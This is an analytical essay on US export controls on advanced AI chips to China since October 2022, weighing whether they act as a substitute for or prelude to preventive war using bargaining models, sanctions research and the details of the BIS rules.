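# Export controls on AI chips as economic preventive war

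## Preventive war, export controls and compute

Economic preventive war is a label for the use of trade restrictions, instead of armed force, to keep a rival state from growing stronger. Writers have applied it, or similar phrases, to the contest between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). Since October 2022 the US government has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and to the machines and software needed to produce them. A few weeks before the restrictions began, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that the country must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The dispute over the label reflects an older question of whether a strong state that expects a rival to catch up can withhold goods instead of going to war, or whether doing so only delays the war.

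### Preventive war and preemptive attack

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects its rival to be stronger later, even though the rival has no attack under way. The political scientist Jack Levy sums up the reasoning as "better now than later" in *Preventive War* (2011). Japan's decision to fight Russia in 1904 is an example. Russia was about to finish the trans-Siberian railway, which would make it a much stronger military power in East Asia. It was also enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur, its naval base on the Chinese coast. Levy counts Japan's fear of facing a stronger Russia later among the reasons it went to war.

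A government launches a preemptive attack when it believes that the enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first. The textbook case is Israel's raid on Egypt's airfields on 5 June 1967. Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai desert and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and Israel's government argued that it could not wait. Historians still dispute how close Egypt was to attacking, but preemptive and preventive wars still differ in motive. A government that preempts would, on Levy's account, rather have no war but thinks it has lost that choice, whereas a government that chooses preventive war wants to fight soon because it expects to do worse in a later war.

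A state may start a preventive war because it expects a rival to grow stronger and demand better terms later. A settlement that matched the two sides' relative strength would spare both the damage of war, but the terms would change as their strength changed. Suppose two states dispute a province, and the weaker gives way because the stronger could take it by force. If the weaker state will have the larger army in ten years, it can then demand the province back, and perhaps more, and no promise it makes today will hold it to the old terms (theorists call this the commitment problem). The declining state therefore compares a destructive war on good terms now with peace on steadily worse terms, and it may choose the war. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War*, a teaching page, adds that the two sides will reach a settlement once the power shift is over. The danger of war comes before then, while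 the declining state can see the shift coming and still has time to act.

Decline does not always lead to war. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet or the Chinese nuclear programme during the Cold War. According to Levy, the temptation to attack grows when the declining state expects a large, fast and permanent power shift, or when its rival is about to cross a military threshold in a single step, as with a first nuclear weapon. The temptation is weaker when the declining state can protect itself in other ways, such as finding allies or rearming. Bismarck likened preventive war to suicide for fear of death because attacking is itself a gamble.

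Some technologists expect AI to produce a power shift of this kind. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could tempt states into war. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and they judge the probability of such a war low in absolute terms. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), argues that stability depends on what leaders believe a rival's AI can do. On that view, a government might attack to forestall an AI-enabled first strike that was never technically possible.

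### What an export control is

A declining state can also try to slow the rise itself. Economic prevention is the attempt to do this by withholding goods, technology or money instead of using force. Technology denial is a narrower form, in which a state refuses another the equipment, materials or know-how that one particular programme needs. The usual legal tool is the export control, a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or services abroad or requires a licence to do so. In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. BIS is small for this job. In 2023 the journalist Alex Palmer reported in The New York Times Magazine that it had about 350 agents and officers and a 2022 budget of just over $140 million, about an eighth of the cost of one Patriot air-defence battery.

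Export controls start from lists of restricted goods, many of them dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. During the Cold War the United States and its allies coordinated their lists through a body called CoCom, and since 1996 a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has done similar work. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that buyers have a harder time getting around a ban when the main suppliers all restrict the same item. But *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, concludes that the controls did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union and that enforcement weakened as the regime grew.

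A company that wants to ship a listed item has to apply for a licence, and officials can announce in advance that they will presume refusal, as they did for advanced AI chips in 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* pointed out that this licence requirement worked in practice as a ban.

The 2022 rule required a licence for chips based on their performance, not their product names. The first version covered only chips that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition was included because large AI models run on many chips wired together, so a powerful chip for a games console, which works alone, did not need a licence. The drawback of a fixed threshold is that manufacturers know exactly what they may still sell. *Why the United States Is Losing the Tech War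 With China* (Evers, 2024) recounts how Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, soon developed a new chip for Chinese customers that met the rules. Later rules changed the thresholds and, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, brought many more Chinese companies and chipmaking tools under control.

Chips cross several borders before anyone uses them, so a rule that bound only American exporters would miss much of the trade. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends the licence requirement to foreign goods made with American software or equipment. The rule is powerful because every advanced chip factory relies on American technology. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, would risk its own supply of American machines if it filled a forbidden Chinese order. The US government had already used very similar measures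 against HiSilicon, the chip-design arm of the Chinese company Huawei, and they drove it out of the market for several years.

### Compute and the chip chokepoints

Denial works only if the rival needs something that others can withhold. For AI, this is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run their systems, which comes mostly from specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes three technical inputs to AI: data, the algorithms that specify what to do with it, and compute. Training, in which a model processes vast amounts of data and adjusts its internal settings, is the most compute-intensive part of building the model and can occupy thousands of chips in one data centre. Running the finished model also takes chips, and each extra copy takes more. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers began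 to train AI systems on graphics chips, which allowed the systems to grow far larger. For language models in particular, general performance improves predictably as developers apply more compute.

Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that have to be manufactured and shipped, so a government can keep them from a buyer. Sastry and colleagues add that large clusters of chips are hard to hide, because of their size and electricity use, and that computing power is easy to measure. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AI companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their work. He therefore expects other countries to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by the computing power they have for adapting and running the systems.

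Chips also depend on unusually few firms. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the leading AI chips, and in 2022 one brokerage estimated Nvidia's share of AI chip sales in China at 95 percent. Part of that dominance came from CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which programmers find very hard to leave. The designers rely on electronic design automation software, for which CSIS named three leading suppliers, all headquartered in the United States. Foundries, above all the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), make the AI chips that Nvidia and AMD design. For their most advanced chips, the foundries use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light of a very short wavelength. The Dutch company ASML has been the only supplier of those machines. China traditionally did the last stage of production, assembly, testing and packaging,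 where margins are thin, while Evers puts the American designers' share of the value added at 54 percent.

A chokepoint is a stage that the whole supply chain must pass through and that a few firms control. *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026) compares these chokepoints to geographic ones like the Strait of Hormuz, and notes that most of them formed at the height of globalisation, as companies sought efficiency. No single country controls all of the chokepoints for chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts silicon wafers and advanced optics among them, and observes that American export controls rely on the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

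Chokepoints also weaken over time. CSIS's *Economic Warfare and Military Power* suggests asking whether the adversary can substitute the missing input, and how quickly and cheaply it can adjust. In January 2023 the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, described the chip controls as a bet that impairing China's capabilities at once was worth more than keeping leverage for later. It thought the bet was sound in the short term but much shakier in the long term, because the chokepoints would weaken and foreign firms had a strong commercial reason to fill the gap left by American suppliers. Compute is also only one factor in AI capability. Some specialised systems, including military ones, need little of it, and better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

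### Substitute or prelude

If denial does slow the rival, one reading is that it takes the place of force. If the expected power shift is what makes war attractive, anything that shrinks the shift weakens the case for war. McCormack and Pascoe (2017) model this idea in *Sanctions and Preventive War* and conclude that sanctions can smooth out shifts in power that would otherwise end in preventive war. They also point out that a state using sanctions to hold its position may end up worse off than when it started even if the sanctions worked, because the fair comparison is with what would have happened without them. That is correct, but it makes this reading of denial as a substitute for war hard to refute, since a defender of any disappointing control can say that things would have been worse without it.

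Iran was under an embargo during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, and its forces depended on Western weapons and spare parts. By the end of the war, according to Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, 12 of Iran's original 500 helicopters still worked, and the country had 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered beforehand. These figures show how severely denying a country weapons and parts can weaken its army. They are weaker evidence that denial prevents wars, since Iran was already fighting one.

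On the other reading, denial is a prelude to war. It buys time, but the rival finds substitutes, and the declining state must again choose between fighting and accepting the rival's rise, having publicly called that rise intolerable. *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict* (Lektzian and Sprecher 2007) found that military force becomes significantly more likely after a sanction. This was especially true for democracies, because their leaders commit themselves in front of voters, who may punish them for backing down, while domestic pressure leads them to choose sanctions that cost their own country little. The finding should be read with caution, since disputes serious enough to lead to sanctions are already more likely to turn violent, and many sanctions aim to change a government's policy, whereas the chip controls aim to slow the development of a capability.

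Both readings can be true of the same policy at different strengths or times. In McCormack and Pascoe's model, sanctions that are too weak leave the power shift in place, and sanctions that are too severe can push the target to arm quickly or to attack before they take effect. A control might likewise substitute for force for a decade, then stop doing so once the rival has built its own supply. The target of the controls may also be the one that attacks first. Dale Copeland, whose argument appears alongside Levy's, explains Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as a desperate preventive war by a country that expected to lose access to vital resources. Evers's worst case for the chip controls is similar, with China invading Taiwan and seizing TSMC.

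### A disputed label

Evers comes closest to the phrase "economic preventive war" when he calls American technology policy "preventive economic war". He thinks the policy is meant to keep China from catching up, and he compares it with earlier contests between declining and rising powers. His claim draws on Chen and Evers (2023), who study in *Wars without Gun Smoke* how such rivals turn global supply chains into economic weapons and why companies help or resist them. Others have used the language of war without mentioning prevention. Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, saw the start of a "full-scale economic war" in Project Syndicate's *The Great Chips War*. Palmer wrote that the October 2022 rule amounted to declaring economic war, and Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) called it an "economic bomb". American officials do not describe the controls in these terms.

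Levy reserves "preventive war" for military responses to a shift in military power, which is the best reason to reject the label for chip controls. He also gives a reason to take it seriously. In a footnote, he lists other ways to forestall decline, including covert action, rearmament, alliances and other forms of containment, and says they have the same aim. Chip controls fit that description well, so they may share a purpose with preventive war without being one. Even "economic war" may be too strong. CSIS described the 2022 policy as "strangling with an intent to kill", but it was referring to large parts of China's technology industry, and it noted that Washington was not trying to force the whole country into recession.

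*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls export controls a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips, by analogy with the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the paper, their main aim is to limit the ability of adversaries, China in particular, to buy or build such chips. Non-proliferation and preventive war therefore overlap more as names for the controls than they first seem to, even though the nuclear analogy suggests a concern with dangerous technology in anyone's hands.

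Calling a policy preventive is a claim about its motive. Levy warns that few wars have a single cause and that calling a war preventive can hide its other causes. The same goes for export controls, which the US government has also defended as a way to keep American chips out of Chinese weapons. Also, if withholding chips already counts as war, nobody can sensibly ask whether it makes war less likely. It is clearer to call the withholding "economic prevention" and keep "preventive war" for the use of force.

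## Why a declining state attacks, and how denial could remove the reason

Whether economic prevention can replace preventive war depends on why a declining state would want to fight. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), traced preventive war to the commitment problem. He distinguished this from wars that start because each side hides or exaggerates its strength and resolve, so the other misjudges what it will accept. When the commitment problem is the cause, two governments can agree entirely about who is stronger and still fail to settle.

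In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack even if it does not expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. German leaders in 1914 watched Russia's army grow and worried that a stronger Russia would back the Slav movements in the Balkans that threatened to break up Austria-Hungary, which it could do without invading anyone. A Russian promise of restraint would not have been credible, because Russia would later have been tempted to press its advantage and a weaker Austria would have had to give way. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

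In this account, the problem can arise even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other's motives. A rising state may sincerely want peace, and its rival may know that, but the shift in relative strength still gives the rising state an incentive to ask for more. Reassurance about intentions therefore does little to help.

### A worked example

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A is stronger now but declining. If they fight in the first period, A wins with probability pH, and the winner keeps the prize in both periods. If they wait, A's chance of winning a war in the second period is only pL. War costs cA for A and cB for B. In each period A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or fights. The declining state also makes the offers in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006).

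The way to solve the example is to start from the end. In the second period B could fight and expect 1 − pL − cB, so it will refuse any smaller share, and A can keep at most pL + cB. In the first period A can keep at most the whole prize, 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + pL + cB to A, while an immediate war is worth 2pH − cA. A attacks if the war is worth more, which rearranges to:

2pH − pL − (cA + cB) > 1

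Suppose pH is 0.8, pL is 0.3 and each side's war costs are 0.1. The left side is then 1.1, and A attacks because war gives it 1.5, while the best peace B will keep to gives it 1.4.

This war leaves A with 1.5 and B with 0.3. Both would do better with a division that gave A 0.8 and B 0.2 in each period, for totals of 1.6 and 0.4. They would accept that deal if someone could enforce it. But in the second period B could expect 0.6 by fighting, so it would no longer accept 0.2, and A knows this from the start.

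Denial affects pL, A's later odds. If A can withhold enough from B to keep those odds at 0.5, the left side falls to 0.9 and A prefers peace. A also prefers peace if war is expensive enough, even when A does nothing to slow B down.

| Case | pH | pL | Total war costs | 2pH − pL − costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denial | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | A attacks |
| Weak denial | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 1.05 | A attacks |
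| Denial that holds | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Peace |
| No denial, costly war | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Peace |

With war costs of 0.2, A attacks if its later odds of winning, pL, are below 0.4. Denial that raises pL from 0.3 to 0.35 slows B, but A still attacks.

Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the rising state's bargaining position improves from one period to the next by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. The position is measured by what the rising state could secure by fighting. In the example without denial, B could secure 0.3 by fighting now and 0.6 by fighting later, so the improvement is 0.3, more than the 0.2 that war would waste. Denial that holds cuts the improvement to 0.1, which is less than that waste.

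In his version for a prize that lasts indefinitely, war destroys a fraction d of everything in dispute. If both states care about the distant future almost as much as the present, they fight when the rising state's chance of winning is due to grow by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a gain of about 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys three tenths, the gain has to be about 43 points. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, because a state's chance of winning can't grow by more than 100 points. A nuclear exchange would plausibly destroy that much.

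Denial can leave even the denied state better off than an attack would. B ends up with 0.4 when A holds pL at 0.5, but only 0.3 if A attacks. Fearon similarly noticed that a rising state can have reason to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. He interpreted the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as an example. Denial imposes a limit that the rising state could not credibly promise to observe. B is still unlikely to be grateful, because it would have had 0.6 if A had neither attacked nor withheld anything, and a government that sees its growth slowed by export controls has no direct evidence that they prevented a war.

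Two assumptions in the example may make peace look easier or harder than it is in practice. First, the declining state, A, makes the offers, which helps peace. If B made them instead, A would get only pL − cA in the second period and would attack whenever 2pH − pL was greater than 1. Denial would then have to keep pL at 0.6 or above, rather than the 0.5 that was enough before. Second, B cannot hand over more than the whole first-period prize, which makes war more likely. Without denial, B falls only 0.1 short of matching what A could get by fighting, and it could borrow that amount against its stronger future. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) adds a bond market to the bargaining model for this reason. It concludes that higher interest on government debt makes preventive war more likely, and supports this with data on pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992.

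### Delay and slow shifts

Many people defend denial as a way to buy time, which the model can represent with an extra period before the other two. Denial then delays B's rise by one period without making it smaller. A's chance of winning is 0.8 in the first two periods and falls to 0.3 in the third.

The two states can avoid war in the first period by splitting the prize 0.8 to 0.2, which is what each would expect to win by fighting. A loses nothing by waiting because its odds will be just as good in the second period, and if it cares a little less about later costs than present ones, it strictly prefers to wait. In the second period, however, A faces the same choice as in the original example. The left side is again 1.1, so A attacks. B's first-period concessions don't affect this decision because they are already spent.

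The delay still gives a period of peace, during which something else may change. If total war costs rose from 0.2 to 0.3 while A waited, the left side would fall to 1, and A would no longer gain by attacking. B might also lose interest in the prize, or the two sides might find a way to enforce a deal. Pure delay helps only if some such change happens.

Military prevention can fail in the same way. The example assumes that victory settles the dispute permanently, but in *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the usual commitment account never explains how fighting resolves the commitment problem that caused it. If an attack only sets B's programme back by one period, A has gone to war for a delay that denial might have achieved with smaller losses.

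Slowing the shift is more promising than postponing it because it gives B more time to compensate A, but it may not be enough. Powell's condition describes large, rapid shifts, and the political scientist Colin Krainin has argued that slow ones can also cause war. On the scale above, suppose that war would destroy a fifth of the prize, so that a gain of more than 25 points leads to war. B's chance of winning is due to rise by 30 points in six steps of 5, each well below that threshold. But A anticipates the full 30-point rise, and B can compensate A only while the rise is under way, by giving it the whole prize for those six periods. If A cares enough about the years that follow, this is too little, and A attacks at the start. Against a patient rival, denial has to reduce the total size of the shift.

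### Sanctions that are too weak or too severe

McCormack and Pascoe's model adds the option of sanctions to this kind of bargaining and treats them as a way to smooth a power shift. According to Peace Science Digest, sanctions in the model must lower consumption in both countries and move military power toward the country that imposes them. If sanctions did not lower the sender's consumption, every declining state would impose them, and if they did not affect military power, they would have no bearing on preventive war.

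Denial can prevent war only if it doesn't cost the sender too much. In the example, A gets 1.6 from peace with denial and 1.5 from war, so if the controls cost A more than 0.1 in lost trade and enforcement, it would rather fight. Powell describes a related reason for war that involves no change in relative power. A state may attack because maintaining the forces to deter a threat forever would cost more than trying to remove it once. A permanent embargo also has costs that recur every year.

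Weak sanctions fail, as weak denial does in the table. Severe sanctions can provoke the target to attack, because it can make the same calculation as the sender. Suppose B would win a war today with probability 0.7 and expects a new embargo to cut that probability to 0.1. With total war costs of 0.2, the left side of the formula for B is 1.4 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.1, so B strikes before the embargo takes effect. The formula assumes that the other side would give up the whole first-period prize to keep the peace. Governments seldom attach such an offer to an embargo, so a real target might fight at worse odds.

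The range of sanctions that are neither too weak nor too severe depends on how much the target relies on the sender's goods. McCormack and Pascoe discuss two cases in which governments imposed sanctions to destroy an adversary's military capability. One is the American embargo that left Iran with few working helicopters by the end of its war with Iraq. Iran's defence budget and armed forces had grown dramatically before the sanctions, but once the supply of Western parts stopped, it had to use poor-quality replacements. Peace Science Digest adds that Iran got less than a quarter of the aircraft it had budgeted for. On this reading, the sanctions were severe enough to weaken Iran without pushing it to attack to escape them.

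McCormack and Pascoe's test, a comparison with what would have happened without sanctions, would require knowing that the United States would otherwise have fought a better-armed Iran, which nobody can observe. Iran's dependence also made an embargo unusually effective, because helicopters soon stop flying without spare parts. Chips that a buyer already owns keep working for years, so an embargo on chips mostly slows the growth of the buyer's stock and does little to reduce it.

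In *Deterrence and Preventive Sanctions*, Di Lonardo and Tyson model sanctions and military intervention together and compare this model with one in which sanctions are impossible. They find that sanctions can substitute for the threat of force or complement it. Under some conditions, sanctions make the threat of intervention an effective deterrent, while under others the threat already deters, which makes sanctions less effective at preventing or reducing bad behaviour. They also explain that the historical record settles little because governments choose when to impose sanctions, so the cases are not a fair sample.

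### When the rival chooses to arm

In the example, B's rise happens on its own, like population growth. But states often choose to become stronger, by building up an army or starting a weapons programme, and they know that others are watching. As *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* in Political Violence at a Glance explains, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have shown that if everyone can see a military investment and it takes time to make the state stronger, the commitment problem never leads to war, because the threat of attack deters the investment.

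In the example, if B does not arm, A's odds stay at 0.8 in both periods and B gets 0.3 in total. If B arms openly and pL would fall to 0.3, A attacks, and B again gets 0.3 but has paid for the weapons. So B does not arm, and there is no war.

War then happens only under uncertainty. A state that wants a large change in the balance of power has reason to keep its investment secret or ambiguous, so its rival has to act on suspicion. Suppose A puts the probability that B is arming at q. If A attacks, it gets 1.5. If A accepts the usual 0.8 in the first period and waits, it gets 0.9 in the second if B has not armed and 0.4 if B has. Waiting is worth 1.7 − 0.5q, so A attacks when q is above 0.4. A government that attacks when it thinks the probability is 45 percent will find more often than not that there was nothing to prevent, as the United States did after it invaded Iraq in 2003.

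Denial can have the uncomfortable side effect of encouraging B to arm. Suppose it shrinks the shift, so that B's arming would only lower pL to 0.5. A no longer attacks when it sees B arm, and B gets 0.4 by arming against 0.3 by holding back. B therefore arms as long as the weapons cost less than 0.1. It builds a smaller programme that A tolerates, whereas the threat of war would have deterred the large one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how reliable the deterrence was and how damaging a mistaken war would have been.

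### Waiting until the programme looks close to success

When a rival's programme takes years, a state can choose when to act. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state that is trying to build a nuclear weapon while another state watches with imperfect intelligence. If the two cannot reach a deal, the observer attacks only when success seems imminent, because an earlier attack would mean fighting a war over a programme that might have taken decades or failed. In the three-period example, the delay also led A to wait, since it gained nothing by fighting before its odds were about to fall.

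In Bas and Coe's model, a weapons programme has to pass through two stages, and in each period the observer may or may not learn which stage it has reached. If the programme is at least as likely to enter the last stage in a given period as it is to finish a weapon from there, an observer that gets no news eventually becomes almost certain that the programme is in its last stage. If finishing is more likely, the observer's suspicion levels off. With a 10 percent chance per period of reaching the last stage and a 30 percent chance of finishing from there, an observer without news never puts the chance that the programme is in its last stage above about 26 percent, because a programme that had got that far would probably have produced a weapon already. An observer that requires more certainty than that will not attack without fresh intelligence, so the weapon may come as a surprise.

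The evidence fits the timing, although attacks are rare at every stage. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises data on 219 cases. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6 percent of cases where success was an estimated four years away or less, and in 1.9 percent where it was further off. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success was near. The exact size of the difference in actual attacks means little because it rests on about a dozen events at most. The difference in how often governments considered an attack is much larger and better evidence for the theory.

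Bas and Coe also conclude that policies meant to delay a nuclear programme or improve intelligence about it may encourage proliferation instead. An observer that believes a programme is far from success has less reason to attack, and may still be waiting when the programme succeeds. For economic prevention, this suggests that export controls can reduce the short-run risk of war partly by making the observer complacent.

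In related work on non-proliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach a deal when a programme is rudimentary or close to success. The threat of sanctions enforces an early deal, while the threat of immediate conflict enforces a late one. The late deal must also be more generous, so a state that expects to be offered one will refuse the early deal and continue its programme. Denial meant to make a rival negotiate may therefore work better if the rival believes that terms will not improve with time.

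### Where chips fit the model badly

In all of these arguments, power is the probability of winning a war, and denial changes it by a known amount. But nobody knows how many percentage points a given number of AI chips adds to that probability. Chip controls limit compute, which affects what a country's AI systems can do, and those systems affect its economy and armed forces, but each effect depends only loosely on the one before. A control could sharply cut a rival's chip supply and barely change pL, or, if AI turns out to decide wars, it could matter more than any past arms embargo.

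The date and size of the shift are also uncertain. The example has one scheduled drop in A's odds, while forecasts of AI range from steady improvement to a sudden leap. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* finds that less probable but more extreme shifts are the most dangerous, and a leap to AGI would be such a shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops AI far beyond human ability. It concludes that the commitment problem in particular adds to a significant risk of war. The post calls such a war pre-emptive, but in the terms used here it would be preventive. Burdette and Demelash think such a war is less likely.

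In the model, A alone decides on sanctions and bears its own share of the cost. But the United States depends on companies, which lose sales, and on other governments, which lose exports and may not share its fear of decline. Their willingness to continue limits how long pL stays high. If the denied state built its own industry and outgrew the embargo after five years, the case would at first resemble the denial that holds in the table, and later the three-period example.

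Selling chips can itself shift power, so each licence resembles a concession of territory that makes the buyer stronger in the next round of bargaining. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, largely because its government believed Stalin would use them to press for more. Powell recounts Fearon's surprising result that if small concessions change the balance of power only by small amounts, the states keep conceding and never fight. War comes when a single concession produces a sudden jump in power. Chip sales could produce such a jump if AI capability has a threshold that a particular quantity of compute would cross, but nobody knows whether it does.

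The costs of war may be the worst fit. For two nuclear powers, they are probably closer to those in the last row of the table, where there is peace with or without denial. Denial still gives A a larger share there. With total war costs of 0.8, split equally, A gets 1.7 if it leaves B alone and 1.9 if it holds pL at 0.5. A government that restricts a rival's technology may be removing its own reason to attack, or it may never have had one, and the restrictions would look the same in either case.

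## The controls of October 2022 and whether they were preventive

Jake Sullivan explained the thinking behind the chip controls at a technology summit on 16 September 2022, three weeks before they came out. In the text published by the White House, he predicted that computing, biotechnology and clean energy would matter most over the coming decade. Much of the speech was about building American strength at home, including $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research. He discussed export controls separately, as a way to protect the country's existing lead.

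Until then, Sullivan said, the United States had used a "sliding scale" for certain key technologies and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. That policy let a rival keep improving as long as the gap did not close. He argued that the strategic environment had changed, and that the United States now needed the largest lead it could get in technologies as basic as advanced logic chips, which calculate, and memory chips, which store data.

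Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia, who interviewed 33 former Biden officials for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), report that one reason for the change was that AI developers can combine many chips. Enough older chips can match the computing power of fewer new ones, though the buyer pays more for hardware and electricity. A two-generation gap therefore stopped looking safe, because a country that far behind in chips might not be far behind in AI.

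Sullivan also said that controls could be "more than just a preventative tool", citing Russia, which he said had resorted to putting dishwasher chips in military equipment after the United States and its allies restricted its supplies earlier that year. By "preventative" he seems to have meant keeping goods away from an adversary, so we can't tell from the word alone whether the policy resembled preventive war. But he also spoke of imposing costs on adversaries and degrading their battlefield capabilities, which goes beyond stopping a rival from catching up.

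### The rule of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in stages from 7 October. Officials expected it to produce about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, nearly all for advanced chips and computers containing them.

BIS required a licence to supply advanced chips to almost any buyer in China, which in practice was a ban. CSIS noted that even an American company could not have the chips in a data centre in China, although a Chinese company could have them in a data centre in another country. A Chinese company that used American software to design such a chip also needed a US licence to send the design abroad for manufacture.

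BIS restricted exports of goods for use in Chinese supercomputers as well as exports of supercomputers themselves. It defined a supercomputer as a system able to perform 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations per second, or 200 quadrillion at lower precision, within about 1,180 cubic metres. Exporters needed a licence for many otherwise permitted goods, including spare parts, if they knew the goods would go into such a machine in China. BIS also tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, a register of foreign bodies to which exports need special permission. They included the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii and the National University of Defense Technology, whose Tianhe supercomputers BIS linked to work on nuclear explosives.

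The controls on chipmaking tools applied to logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and newer (smaller numbers mean newer generations), and to comparably advanced memory chips. SMIC, China's leading foundry, had started mass production at 14 nanometres only in 2022, eight years after Intel. BIS barred older equipment as well as advanced tools from SMIC's 14-nanometre factory, and CSIS concluded that Washington wanted to push Chinese chipmaking below the level it had already reached. In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), Martijn Rasser, a former CIA officer, and Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, described the main goal as a freeze, though they also expected some degradation. BIS also restricted American parts that Chinese companies could use to build their own chipmaking tools.

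The rule also covered the work of US citizens, residents and companies. American law already restricted them from knowingly helping foreign weapons programmes. BIS now required a licence for any help they gave to advanced chip production in China, even if they could not tell what the chips were for. It cited China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. That makes it hard to tell which chips will end up in weapons. Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, and Rasser and Wolf expected this part of the rule to do an outsized share of the damage. ASML withdrew American staff from servicing work soon after the announcement.

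Rasser and Wolf explain that the foreign direct product rule also gave BIS control over every advanced AI chip bound for China, wherever it was made. Chipmaking tools were harder to control this way. Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands could build substitutes for the restricted American machines within months, and the United States had not yet persuaded the Japanese or Dutch government to stop them.

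### The tightening of 2023 and 2024

Nvidia's first chip for the Chinese market under the new limits, the A800, computed about as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to such chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. According to Rhodium Group's *All In*, BIS gave each chip a score for total processing performance and required a licence for data-centre chips that scored 4,800 or more. It also required one for chips that scored 1,600 or more if their performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) was at least 5.92.

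The density test was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of 6.04, so it scores just under 5,000. A chip half that size with the same density would score about 2,500, below the main limit, but would still need a licence under the density test.

BIS also put two of China's leading designers of AI chips, Biren and Moore Threads, on the Entity List, and extended the licence requirement to more countries so that traders could not reroute chips through them. It claimed control over some lithography machines two generations older than the oldest that the Dutch government restricted.

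In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that large AI models need, to the export controls. It also extended the government's control over foreign-made chipmaking tools. Since 2025, the government has both tightened and loosened its policy.

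### Capability or conduct

A preventive policy responds to capabilities that a government expects a rival to gain, but the reasons BIS gave in 2022 included what China had already done. It cited China's "demonstrated intent and ability" to use the goods against American interests, and said that China was using advanced computing to design weapons and monitor its citizens.

The United States already banned exports to China of goods designed for weapons and goods it knew would go into them. The October 2022 rule added commercial goods that had no known military buyer. Rasser and Wolf defended this by calling China's ability to make advanced chips and supercomputers a security risk "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". This is a preventive argument, since it would hold even if no Chinese company had ever diverted a chip to the military.

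Evasion of earlier controls is the best evidence that BIS was responding to conduct. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to the National University of Defense Technology. CSIS reported that the university kept building leading supercomputers with Xeon processors obtained through shell companies. If the armed forces can buy through any civilian firm, a government that wants to keep chips from them may have to refuse every firm. Evasion explains the ban on selling chips better than it explains the limits on chipmaking, because those limits addressed BIS's objection to China producing advanced chips at all.

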